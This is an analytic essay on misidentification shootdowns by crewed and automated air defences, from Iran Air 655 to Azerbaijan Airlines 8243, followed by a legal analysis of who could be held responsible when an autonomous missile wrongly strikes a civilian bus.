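| Iran Air 655, July 1988 | An Iranian fighter | Distance | 290 |
| British Tornado, March 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | Darkness | 2 |
| US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | A ballistic missile | Darkness | 1 |
| US Navy F/A-18F, December 2024 | An anti-ship cruise missile | Darkness | 0 |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, December 2024 | Probably a drone | Cloud | 38 |

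### Iran Air 655: a climbing airliner that the crew thought was diving

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar with computers that track aircraft and guide missiles. Magnetic tapes stored the data the system received and processed, so investigators could compare the radar's measurements with what the crew remembered.

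The tapes recorded an ordinary flight. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17 and climbed steadily on a nearly constant heading while its transponder sent a civilian code. Data from a second American ship, USS Sides, matched the tapes.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially told the public that the Iranian Airbus was diving at more than 500 miles per hour, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and outside the usual air corridor. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that it was climbing at 10,000 feet, inside the corridor, at 400 to 475 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* sets out the differences.

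The officers who assessed the aircraft worked in a room without windows. A lookout could hardly have corrected them, because the airliner was nine miles away when the ship fired. At that distance, its fuselage seen from the front looks about as wide as a small coin fifty metres away.

Aegis tracked the aircraft and guided the missiles, but Captain Will Rogers chose the target, less than four minutes after he first noticed the aircraft as a possible threat. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* recounts that his crew had misread the data on altitude, speed and bearing and told him that a fighter was descending towards the ship. The ship received no answer to its radio warnings, but it had sent most of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

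Identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code, contributed to the misidentification. An operator reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, but the airliner had not sent that code. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) suggested that the operator had left the query pointed at Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and so picked up a genuine reply from an aircraft on the ground.

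Fogarty attributed much of the error to stress and "unconscious distortion of data". Once the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14, one of them called out falling altitudes while the numbers on the display were rising. The large screens made this mistake easier because they showed an aircraft's position but not its altitude. An operator had to read the altitude off a smaller display and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was rising. Crowe, reviewing the inquiry, wanted designers to make altitude easier to read.

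A simple program could have compared those readings correctly, so this case partly supports more automation. A correct reading would have removed one of the crew's reasons for expecting an attack, but it would not have identified the aircraft, since fighters also climb.

Nobody faced lasting punishment. The Secretary of Defense approved the inquiry's findings with the reviewing officers' changes and directed the regional commander to withdraw the only administrative censure. The Navy later awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit for his time in command. Iran sued the United States, which eventually paid compensation to the victims' families.

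### The Tornado that Patriot classed as a missile

At 2:48 in the morning on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado bomber, the second aircraft of a pair, as it returned to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, according to The Register (2004). Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and classifies them by computer. The mistake began in the software, which classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed it was heading for them.

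The computer may have measured the Tornado's speed, range, altitude and angle of descent accurately. The problem was its target profile for an anti-radiation missile, which the aircraft matched while descending to land. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary*, the criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on missiles from all over the world. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

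That recommendation makes sense because loading a worldwide list of threats creates more ways to misidentify friendly aircraft, and including missiles the enemy does not own has no benefit.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have caught the error. The battery queried the Tornado, got no answer, and had no way of telling the friendly aircraft from a missile. FlightGlobal reported that the board suspected the aircraft's IFF equipment had lost power, although it seemed to the two crew members to be working normally, so they had no way of knowing that it wasn't replying. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler IFF mode. Those codes could have saved the aircraft if only the encrypted reply had failed, but not if the equipment was completely dead.

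The board also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working without its normal link to headquarters, because its communications equipment had not arrived. The crew still made the decision to fire, but without the link they had a poorer picture of the air traffic around them.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board found that they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that they had practised against generic threats instead of learning to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when it changed course. *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, published on the Australian Army site The Cove, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes and notes that the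 crew had followed the correct procedures.

Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, explained that the battery had misidentified the aircraft while following its rules of engagement for self-defence, and that no single cause was to blame. This makes it difficult to blame the crew. The people who wrote those rules, set the criteria and sent the battery to war without its communications equipment had each made the error more likely. The British summary names no American as culpable, and because it covers only the British inquiry, it could not settle whether the US Army should discipline anybody.

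### The second Patriot shootdown

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White in his F/A-18 as he returned at night to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The system had produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to later accounts, officers ordered the launchers brought to readiness but did not mean for them to fire. Because the system was set to automatic, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

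If those accounts are right, this is the closest of the five cases to an attack by an autonomous weapon. People had chosen the mode and readied the launchers, but nobody had decided to shoot at that track at that moment. The case also shows a weakness in relying on a supervisor with a veto, who can only stop a launch they know is about to happen.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot in that war. In the third, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot radar for an Iraqi one and fired an anti-radiation missile at it. Nobody died. The pilot's equipment had correctly detected that a radar was tracking the aircraft, but the signal did not show whose radar it was.

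Patriot also shot down Iraqi ballistic missiles in 2003, which the panel counted as a substantial success. But the panel found that the system's procedures were largely automatic, that operators had learned to trust the software, and that this approach was better suited to an attack by many missiles than to airspace full of friendly aircraft. According to SpaceNews, the panel wanted operators to have more say in choosing targets. It also criticised the failure to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors.

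The panel also explained why a rare fault could matter. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions while some 60 Patriot units watched the sky, so the units observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If each observation carried a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake, three million observations would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Trials on a test range would be very unlikely to reveal a fault that rare, because nobody runs millions of them.

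The problems with IFF, by contrast, were well known from many training exercises. The panel called the poor performance "not exactly a surprise", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, and was "puzzled" that the deficiency had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. This finding matters more for accountability than anything the two crews did, because officials who had seen the defect recur in exercises for years cannot claim not to have known about it, as an operator with a minute to decide can.

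### What John Hawley found about the operators

After the two shootdowns, the Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, to help find out why Patriot crews had trusted the system so readily. Hawley, who had more than 35 years of experience with air defence systems, traces the problem in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to how the Army had automated Patriot and trained its crews.

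Engineers had automated whatever they could, with little thought for the job left to people, which was to watch a system that was nearly always right and step in when it was wrong. People do this badly because their attention drifts and they lose the practice that would help them recognise an error. Hawley describes the result as unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation.

Training should have compensated, but crews mostly drilled fixed responses. They learned to engage targets quickly but learned much less about when the software was likely to misclassify a track. Hawley rejects the common assumption that operators of more automated systems need less skill.

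His account fits the British board's findings, and it goes beyond the laboratory evidence on automation bias because these operators were afraid and had live missiles. But it is one insider's interpretation of two incidents. Other crews with the same training and software correctly held fire on thousands of aircraft, and nobody knows how many of those crews had overruled a false classification.

### USS Gettysburg and the returning threat of night

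Thirty-six years after the Vincennes, another American Aegis cruiser mistook an aircraft for an attacker. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet from the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the 152-page investigation, which the Navy published almost a year later.

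The Houthi movement in Yemen had fired drones and cruise missiles at the ships that night. The cruiser's crew mistook the Super Hornet, which was carrying equipment to refuel other aircraft, for one of the cruise missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the jet's pilot saw the cruiser's missile coming and at first assumed it was chasing a drone. The missile then turned towards the jet. Nobody suffered a major injury.

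The Gettysburg's crew had good reason to think that some of the objects on their displays were hostile, whereas the Patriot crew in the Tornado case was warned of a type of missile that may never have been fired at them. A real attack makes a warning more likely to be correct, but it also makes people more willing to fire at everything else in the air.

The crew fired on two friendly aircraft, which suggests more than a single slip. A crew that misunderstands where its own aircraft are can make the same mistake with the next one. Navy personnel use the code word "Bittersweet" to warn that friendly forces may be firing on each other, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

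The investigators blamed rushed training and failed equipment as well as a rapid series of mistakes. In published findings quoted by Janes, the Navy stressed that the cruiser had had too few chances to train with the rest of the carrier group. It also cited a lack of "forceful backup", its term for crew members speaking up when a superior seems to be making a mistake. A weapon that works alone has no equivalent safeguard, though this one failed even on a crowded ship.

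The U.S. Navy announced that it had taken "appropriate accountability actions" over this and other accidents during the deployment, but did not say what those actions were. Outsiders can learn a good deal about why the cruiser fired, but cannot tell from the announcement whether the captain, a junior officer or anyone responsible for the failed equipment was held accountable.

### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243: cloud, jamming and two missiles

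Three days later, Russian air defences hit an Azerbaijani airliner near Grozny, in southern Russia. The Embraer 190 crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Preliminary findings pointed to a Pantsir-S, a vehicle carrying radar, missiles and guns, according to Report.az's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* (2026).

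The airport's weather reports from around the time of the strike gave a visibility of 3.5 kilometres in mist, and meteorologists normally speak of fog only below one kilometre. Russian officials spoke of dense fog, and the head of Russia's aviation agency claimed that there was no visibility at a height of 500 metres, as Tengrinews' *Russian aviation agency commented on Azerbaijan Airlines plane crash* reported. Solid cloud did begin somewhere between 800 and 1,400 feet above the airport, and the airliner had climbed through 3,500 feet just before it was hit, according to the data in AeroInside's *Azerbaijan E190 near Aktau on Dec 25th 2024* (2025). The cloud would have hidden the airliner from anyone at the airfield, and conditions at the launcher may have been worse.

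Kazakhstan's preliminary report gives the sequence to the second. Flightradar24's *Azerbaijan Airlines E190 crashes near Aktau* reproduces the main entries, here in Grozny time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:36:50 | Pilots report that both GPS receivers have failed |
| 08:11:42 | Pilots abandon a second landing attempt and decide to return to Baku |
| 08:13:31 | Cockpit recorder picks up a sound like a sonic boom |
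| 08:13:34 | One of three hydraulic systems loses all pressure |
| 08:13:54 | The last hydraulic system loses nearly all its pressure |
| 08:13:56 | Recorder picks up a second boom |

The aircraft had lost the hydraulic power for its controls before the second boom. Calling off a second missile would therefore probably not have saved it, and the engagement needed to be stopped before the first launch.

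Grozny's air traffic controllers knew that an airliner was there because they were talking to its pilots and had just given them directions for the return to Baku. Trend's *Ramzan Kadyrov reiterates condolences over Baku–Grozny aircraft crash* reports that the recorded message announcing an airspace closure called "Carpet" came at 08:21:42, eight minutes after the first boom. The controllers already had the information that the missile crew needed to identify the aircraft. Why it did not reach the crew is a question for Kazakhstan's working group on flights near conflict zones, which is examining coordination between civilian and military bodies, according to DKNews.kz's *What we know about the Embraer crash near Aktau*.

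### An unverified account from the launcher

Neither of Kazakhstan's published reports describes what the missile crew saw or did. The only detailed account comes from documents that the Azerbaijani outlet Minval published in July 2025, including a note supposedly written by a Russian air defence captain. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian officer admits to downing Azerbaijani airliner in reported leak* reports that Minval could not confirm the note was authentic, and Euronews (2025) could not verify it either.

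In the note, the captain's radar detects a target at 08:11 and tracks it. Fog prevents him from confirming it optically. His landline does not work and his mobile reception is poor, and he receives an order by phone to destroy the target. If this is true, the radar found and followed the aircraft automatically, while people identified it and decided to fire.

Caucasian Knot's *Azerbaijani journalists publish names of those involved in AZAL plane crash* summarises further claims that Minval published later. In this version, the captain reported a probable drone at 08:12 and fired at 08:13:27 and 08:13:48. The division's surveillance radars had followed the airliner until 08:09, lost it while it was low, and found it again only after 08:13. That would help to explain the mistake, because the track known to be an airliner would have disappeared minutes before a new, unlabelled one appeared in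 the same area.

The claimed launch times fall four and eight seconds before the two booms, which is plausible for missiles fired at close range. But this is weak evidence that the launch times are authentic, because Kazakhstan had published the times of the booms in February 2025 and a forger could have worked backwards from them. The note's claim that the first missile missed also fits badly with the flight recorder data, which show the hydraulics failing three seconds after the first boom.

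Satellite jamming removed another possible check. The airliner had stopped broadcasting a valid position long before it reached the airport, and for part of the approach it broadcast false ones. The Pantsir's radar could track the aircraft without position broadcasts, but a cautious officer might have used valid ones to identify it.

### An apology, a settlement and no named culprit

President Vladimir Putin apologised within days for a "tragic incident" in Russian airspace without admitting that Russian missiles had caused it. Kazakhstan's preliminary report found damage from objects outside the aircraft. The Times of Central Asia's *"Mayday! Mayday!" Kazakhstan Releases Report on AZAL Plane Crash* (2025) noted that the investigators' stated purpose was to improve safety, not to establish guilt. Air accident investigations normally don't establish guilt, so blame depended on criminal cases,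 and the suspects and most of the evidence were in Russia.

In October 2025 Putin acknowledged that two Russian missiles had exploded near the airliner and promised compensation. He also said the pilots could have landed at Makhachkala, in Russia, but chose to fly on, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin admits Russian responsibility for causing AZAL plane crash in Aktau* (2025). The pilots had no working elevators or ailerons by then. Controllers had told them of haze and low cloud at Makhachkala, while Aktau had good visibility.

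Progress then seemed to reverse. Kazakhstan's interim report of December 2025 concluded that "warhead elements" had presumably caused the damage, but investigators could not establish where the warhead came from. That month, Azerbaijan's foreign minister disclosed that the head of Russia's Investigative Committee had written to say the criminal case had ended, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. Russia reportedly blamed the weather. Bad weather helps explain why the pilots gave up on landing at Grozny, but it does not explain the metal fragments in the plane's tail.

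The two governments settled the matter in April 2026 with a joint statement. According to Lada.kz's *Россия и Азербайджан поставили точку в деле о крушении самолета AZAL* (2026), it provided for compensation and attributed the crash to an unintentional action of "the air defence system" in Russian airspace. In July Russia's foreign minister declared every issue resolved. The joint statement names no officer and attributes the act to equipment, although the unverified accounts describe people giving and relaying an order. Governments could use the same wording after a strike by a weapon that did choose its own target, and outsiders would find it much harder to contradict.

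Kazakhstan's technical findings were still incomplete in March 2026, when its deputy prime minister promised them within a few months. A final report does not seem to have appeared by early October, so the settlement came before the official explanation of what happened.

### Human mistakes and missed attacks

Removing the computer from these engagements would not guarantee better identification. In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, reportedly to a Kuwaiti pilot. If the reports are correct, a trained pilot mistook friendly aircraft for enemies more than once.

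Failing to fire can be just as deadly. On 1 March 2026 a drone that radar had missed killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, and the Army's report assigned no blame. The crew of the Vincennes had a similar disaster in mind when they fired. Fourteen months earlier, Iraqi missiles had struck the frigate USS Stark in the same waters and killed 37 sailors, after its crew failed to defend it. The Navy removed the Stark's captain from command and reprimanded him.

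A commander comparing the two ships could conclude that the Navy punishes officers who fail to shoot but forgives those who shoot the wrong aircraft. Two cases are too few to establish this, and the Stark's captain had made other mistakes. But officers who believe it will fire more readily, whatever the rules of engagement require.

The same trade-off applies to software. Stricter criteria cut false warnings but let more real missiles through, so somebody has to choose how strict each system should be. The criteria chosen for Patriot in 2003 covered threats from around the world, and the British board could criticise that choice because it was on record.

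Many of the decisions in these five cases are excusable because the people who made them feared being hit first. A force that sends a missile to search for supply trucks on a foggy road can rarely use that excuse.

### From crewed systems to weapons without crews

The radar worked reasonably well in most of these cases. The Vincennes measured a climbing aircraft, and Patriot detected a real object descending towards it. The errors arose when a person or a program classified the object. White's F/A-18 is the exception, because the system generated a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. A better means of identification would therefore have prevented more of these deaths than a better radar.

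Someone nearby often had information that could have identified the target. USS Sides had the Iranian airliner's civilian code, and the Grozny controllers were speaking to the Azerbaijani pilots. A crew can ask others for such information, although these crews asked too late or had no working line. A missile without a data link cannot receive it in flight, so every check of this kind has to happen before launch.

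Aircraft are also easier to identify than vehicles. Airliners follow published routes, file flight plans and carry transponders. These aids still failed, and a farmer's truck has none of them. But a force planning an attack on a road may have hours to study it, while the Patriot crew had a minute.

Blame in such cases tends to fall on the crew first and on others later. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. Its cases include the Vincennes, the Patriot and the destroyer USS John McCain, which hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the McCain's crew, but later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software. If a weapon has no crew, investigators may look at the designers sooner, or they may blame whoever pressed the launch button because that person is the easiest to find.

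These cases don't provide an error rate for autonomous weapons, or even for crewed ones, because nobody investigates when an operator sees a false warning and holds fire. They also don't show that a machine acting alone would have done worse. Software would have read the Iranian airliner's altitude correctly, and in the Tornado's case people accepted the software's mistake.

These investigations show how much an inquiry depends on who holds the evidence. The Americans had the Vincennes' tapes and published findings that contradicted their own chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Russia has not published radar data from the Pantsir that hit flight 8243, so the firmest facts about that case come from the aircraft's own recorders, a source investigators would not have if the weapon had hit a truck.

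## Who can be held responsible in law

Russia and Azerbaijan settled the loss of flight 8243 without naming anyone who fired. Who a court could hold responsible for a strike by an autonomous weapon depends on the kind of case. A criminal court considers what each person intended or knew. A claim against a state can succeed without proving any individual guilty, and a court may dismiss a claim against a manufacturer before anyone examines the weapon.

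### A bus on a foggy road

Intelligence staff report three enemy armoured vehicles on a ten-kilometre valley road in thick fog. A colonel orders a strike with a fire-and-forget missile that has a radar seeker and no data link. An operator sets the road as the search area and armoured vehicles as the target type, then launches the missile. The three vehicles have already turned off the road. The missile's software classifies a civilian bus as an armoured personnel carrier, and the explosion kills twenty passengers.

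| | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The order and the settings | Asked about civilian traffic |
| Colonel | The seeker's advertised false rate of 2% for civilian vehicles | Asked about traffic, searched less road, waited |
| Intelligence staff | Five factory buses use the road at that hour | Told the colonel |
| Weapons reviewer | The same 2% figure | Demanded results for each type of vehicle |
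| Manufacturer's engineers | The software took 8 of 40 test buses for armoured vehicles | Told the army |

The engineers had tested 1,000 civilian vehicles, and the software wrongly classified 20 of them as armoured. The advertised error rate of 2% was therefore accurate overall, but the rate for buses was 20%. If the missile's path takes it over all five buses and no real target, and each error is independent, the chance that it attacks a bus is 10% at the advertised rate and 67% at the rate for buses. Nobody in the table knew both the error rate for buses and the number of buses on the road.

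### What the colonel had to check

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty to verify a target on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Sari notes that Britain's military manual applies this duty to anyone with some discretion over the attack, from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier firing on his own initiative. The colonel plainly had discretion, while the operator, who entered settings that somebody else had chosen, had very little.

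Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the right one. The colonel made the legal decision in advance, since an enemy armoured vehicle is a military objective. The missile performed the final check and misidentified the object.

Lawyers disagree about whether a machine may judge if an attack is lawful. ICRC (2026) accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks but insists that people must make this judgment. Sari replies that Article 57 does not reserve it for people. In his view, a sufficiently reliable machine may make the judgment, but people must make it themselves where that is feasible and would be more reliable, other things being equal.

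Whichever view of machines is right, the colonel had probably already broken the duty to verify when the missile left the launcher. His own staff knew about the buses, and asking them would have taken a minute.

But the twenty deaths don't prove a breach by themselves. Attackers must do everything "feasible", meaning practically possible given the military and humanitarian circumstances. The Protocol's drafters rejected a stricter version that would have made attackers guarantee a correct identification. The colonel might have obeyed the law if nobody on the staff had known about the buses and no drone or patrol could have checked the road.

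### How much doubt should stop an attack

Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. Neither article sets a level of doubt, and the manuals and commentaries that Sari compares differ widely. Suppose the colonel believed that a match on this road had a 60% chance of being an enemy armoured vehicle:

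| Source | Standard | Would 60% be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | Seek more information even if the doubt is slight | No |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty | Probably not |
| United Kingdom | Hold fire if the doubt is substantial | Open to argument |
| Norway | More likely than not | Yes |
| United States | An honest belief based on more than speculation | Depends on the colonel's belief and his reasons |

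Sari thinks the required certainty should vary with the military advantage and the risk of misidentification, and that looking for a fixed threshold is a mistake. An attack along a bus route would therefore require more certainty than one in an empty desert.

Software can apply a version of this rule by holding fire when its confidence in a match falls below a set level. Sari accepts this as a way to respect the presumption. Copeland, whom he cites, argues that words such as "doubt" refer to human thought, so a state may insist that people apply the rule themselves.

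The software version has a practical weakness in the bus case. A seeker might give the bus a confidence score of 96%, well above its cut-off, because the bus closely resembles a stored profile. The best reason for doubt was that the timetable listed five buses, but the software had no information about them.

### Why an honest mistake usually defeats a criminal charge

Failing to verify a target is a breach of the law of war, but it isn't automatically a war crime. Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

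The colonel and the operator both believed that the missile would hit an enemy vehicle. Heller, a law professor who has advised the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, gives a nearly identical example in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). A soldier attacks what he believes is a tank, but it turns out to be a Red Cross ambulance. Heller says the soldier has not committed a war crime, even if his mistake was grossly negligent, because he didn't intend or knowingly risk an attack on an ambulance.

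Judges can reject a claim of mistake, and the less reasonable a belief is, the harder it is to accept that anyone held it. The colonel could cite the intelligence report and the advertised error rate, which would probably defeat the charge. His country's military law might still punish his failure to ask about traffic as neglect of duty.

### Accepting a high error rate

In a variant of this case, the colonel has seen the engineers' test results and the bus timetable. He knows that if the armoured vehicles have gone, the missile has a 67% chance of attacking a bus. He hopes they are still there and orders the launch.

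He doesn't want to hit a bus, so a prosecutor at the ICC would have to prove he was aware that he would hit one in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have disagreed about what this means. In 2007, judges in the case of Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga thought that accepting a substantial risk could be enough. Judges in a later case rejected that reading. In 2014, the appeal judges in Lubanga's case settled on virtual certainty, and a 67% risk falls well short of that.

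Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, is easier to prove. Customary international law sometimes accepts it as a basis for war crimes, according to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022). The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so in 2003, when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. In a court other than the ICC, a prosecutor who could rely on that precedent would have a serious case against the better-informed colonel.

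Supporters of this lower standard can argue that a person who knowingly fires a weapon that often confuses buses with troop carriers has accepted that it may attack either. Opponents can reply that all weapons sometimes hit the wrong thing, and that commanders accept some risk to civilians whenever they use artillery near a town. A court would therefore have to decide what error rate was too high to be justified by the expected military gain, and no treaty sets one.

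Repeated launches make the question harder. If the colonel ordered four such strikes on four mornings when the armoured vehicles had gone, the chance of hitting at least one bus would be about 99%. A prosecutor could argue that the colonel was virtually certain to kill civilians. The colonel's lawyer could answer that each charge concerns one attack, and that none of the four was certain to kill civilians. No court seems to have decided this point for an autonomous weapon.

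Prosecutors would find it easier to act against a colonel who learned that a missile had hit a bus, then used the same type of missile on the same road the next day and hit another. Heller argues that an operator could hardly plead ignorance after a weapon had already acted unpredictably, especially if it had violated the law. But this depends on somebody finding out what the first missile hit, which may take days in fog or never happen.

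### The general above the colonel

Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control. A military commander can be guilty if he "should have known" about the crimes, a much lower standard than Article 30's. A general who ignored repeated warnings about the colonel's launches might seem liable under this standard.

However, Article 28 applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the colonel made an honest mistake, he committed no crime, so the general is not guilty under this article, no matter how careless the general was. Prosecutors can't treat the missile as the guilty subordinate either. Nearly all scholars accept that command responsibility does not apply between a human commander and a machine, according to Heller, who names two exceptions. If the colonel was guilty, the ordinary rules of command responsibility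 would apply to the general.

### The reviewer and the engineers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC wants reviewers to examine whether the target profile describes only military objectives, how accurately the sensor detects the relevant features, and how reliable the software is. The weapon must be capable of lawful use in all normal or expected circumstances. If the army expected to fire the missile at public roads, reviewers needed test results from roads.

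The ICRC also argues that a weapon whose output its users cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing" and therefore unlawful by nature. The missile in the bus case probably doesn't fit that description, because the engineers could predict how often it would mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle, even if they couldn't explain each error. On that evidence, a reviewer could have approved it for areas without buses.

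The colonel was less cautious than most forces, which use autonomous weapons mainly away from civilians. The ICRC finds that almost all of these weapons are supervised by an operator who can intervene. The reviewer could have made both conditions part of the approval, but he accepted a summary figure instead. That may be incompetent and may put the state in breach of Article 36, but it is very different from intending to kill bus passengers.

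The engineers knew the most about the weapon's weakness. Heller discusses a similar case, in which a weapon kills policemen because it can't tell their uniforms from military ones. The officer who activates it doesn't know this, but the programmer does. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

Aiding normally requires that someone else commit a crime, and the officer in the example has not committed one. The Rome Statute allows a person to commit a crime through someone who is not criminally responsible, but a prosecutor would still have to prove the programmer's own intent and knowledge. The engineers in the bus case knew that the software confused buses with armoured vehicles, but they did not know that a colonel would send the missile down a bus route.

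### Suing the manufacturer

The passengers' families might have better prospects in a civil court, where they could win compensation by proving negligence or a defective design. Relatives of some of the people killed on Iran Air 655 sued in the United States, accusing the government of operating the Vincennes negligently and several companies of designing Aegis defectively. In *Nejad v. United States*, Tashima describes another suit over the same flight, brought by the families of four passengers against the government and twelve defence contractors.

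The federal appeals court for the western United States dismissed the first group's claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Judge Reinhardt, who wrote the decision, first rejected the argument that the case was too political for a court. He held that judges could review military decisions and that awarding money would not interfere with operations.

The claim against the government failed because people can sue the United States only where Congress has consented, and Congress has not consented to claims arising from combat "during time of war". Reinhardt held that this covered the undeclared conflict in the Gulf. He reasoned that Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make troops cautious in battle, and that it would make little sense to compensate a few victims of negligence when war deliberately harms so many others. He also doubted that many Americans would want to punish service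 members for acting to save their own lives. The government would have been immune even if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately.

The manufacturers had no immunity of their own, but the court held that federal law displaced the claims against them. Reinhardt wrote that in combat "no duty of reasonable care is owed" to the people against whom authorised force is directed. Making the manufacturers pay would have created such a duty indirectly.

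If American forces had fired the missile at the bus, the families would face the same obstacles. Some of Reinhardt's reasons fit their case badly, since the colonel had time to plan and nobody was attacking him. But the decision applies to any combat activity, regardless of how carefully anyone carried it out.

The engineers' silence about the buses might weaken a different defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corporation* (1988). It protects contractors whose equipment conformed to reasonably precise specifications that the government had approved, provided they warned the government about dangers that only they knew of. The manufacturer in the bus case gave no such warning, so it could lose this defence but still rely on *Koohi*. It is uncertain how far *Koohi* would help. *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*, a Congressional Research Service report,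 found significant disagreement among American courts about how broadly the combat exception protects contractors.

### What the state owes

To hold a state responsible, a claimant must show that the conduct was the state's and that it broke one of the state's international obligations. The first is easy to show in the bus case because a colonel in the armed forces ordered the launch. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it.

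Autonomy changes little about the state's legal responsibility. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that the state is always responsible because a commander has to authorise the weapon's deployment. If a machine could change its own rules beyond a set framework, the article proposes treating it much like an organ of the state. The missile had a fixed target profile, so the families would not need that theory.

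Proving a breach is harder, but the claimant can combine failures that a criminal court would examine one defendant at a time. The staff had the timetable, the colonel didn't ask for it, and the reviewer accepted a summary. Together, these failures could show that the state didn't do everything feasible to verify the target, even if none of these people was guilty of a crime. But if everybody had taken all feasible precautions, the state could argue that hitting the bus was a reasonable mistake and that it owed nothing.

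The claimant also needs a court with power over the state. Iran took the Flight 655 case to the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states. The United States had already offered the victims' families payments "for humanitarian reasons", according to the US Department of Justice. The department described the payments as ex gratia, meaning the government did not accept a legal duty to pay.

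The two governments signed a set of agreements on 9 February 1996, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million. The International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* sets aside $61.8 million of this for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The rest settled other claims between the two countries. The text expresses "deep regret" but contains no admission of liability, and it states that the agreement is not a legal precedent.

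The International Court of Justice removed the case from its list on 22 February, according to its *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*. The families received money more than seven years after the shootdown, but they never got a ruling on whether the United States had broken the law. The families of the bus passengers could end up with less, because they would need their own government to take up the claim and the other state to negotiate or accept a court's jurisdiction.

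### The argument that nobody is left to blame

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the best-known version of the accountability gap in 2007. He argued that using weapons with sophisticated artificial intelligence would be unethical unless somebody could be held responsible for what the weapons did. In his view, a programmer who had warned of the weapon's limits would not be to blame if the army accepted them. It would be unfair to hold a commander responsible for actions he could neither predict nor control, and punishing the machine would make no sense.

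Human Rights Watch argued in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap* that fully autonomous weapons would leave gaps in both direct criminal responsibility and command responsibility, and that people who sued would face serious obstacles.

Sparrow's argument does not apply well to the bus strike. He was concerned with machines whose choices their builders and users cannot predict or control, and he regarded existing weapons as similar to other long-range weapons. This missile compared echoes with a fixed profile, and its makers had measured how often it misclassified buses. Some people could have foreseen the strike, but they did not share what they knew. The Human Rights Watch report applies better, because the colonel, the general and the manufacturer may all escape liability.

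Heller's main reply is that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier. Human soldiers also kill civilians by honest mistake, and nobody goes to prison for those deaths either. The gap in responsibility is an argument against autonomous weapons only if they cause more of these unpunishable deaths than soldiers do. In the case of the bus, he could fairly say that a gunner who fired at the same shape on a thermal sight would have had the same defence as the colonel.

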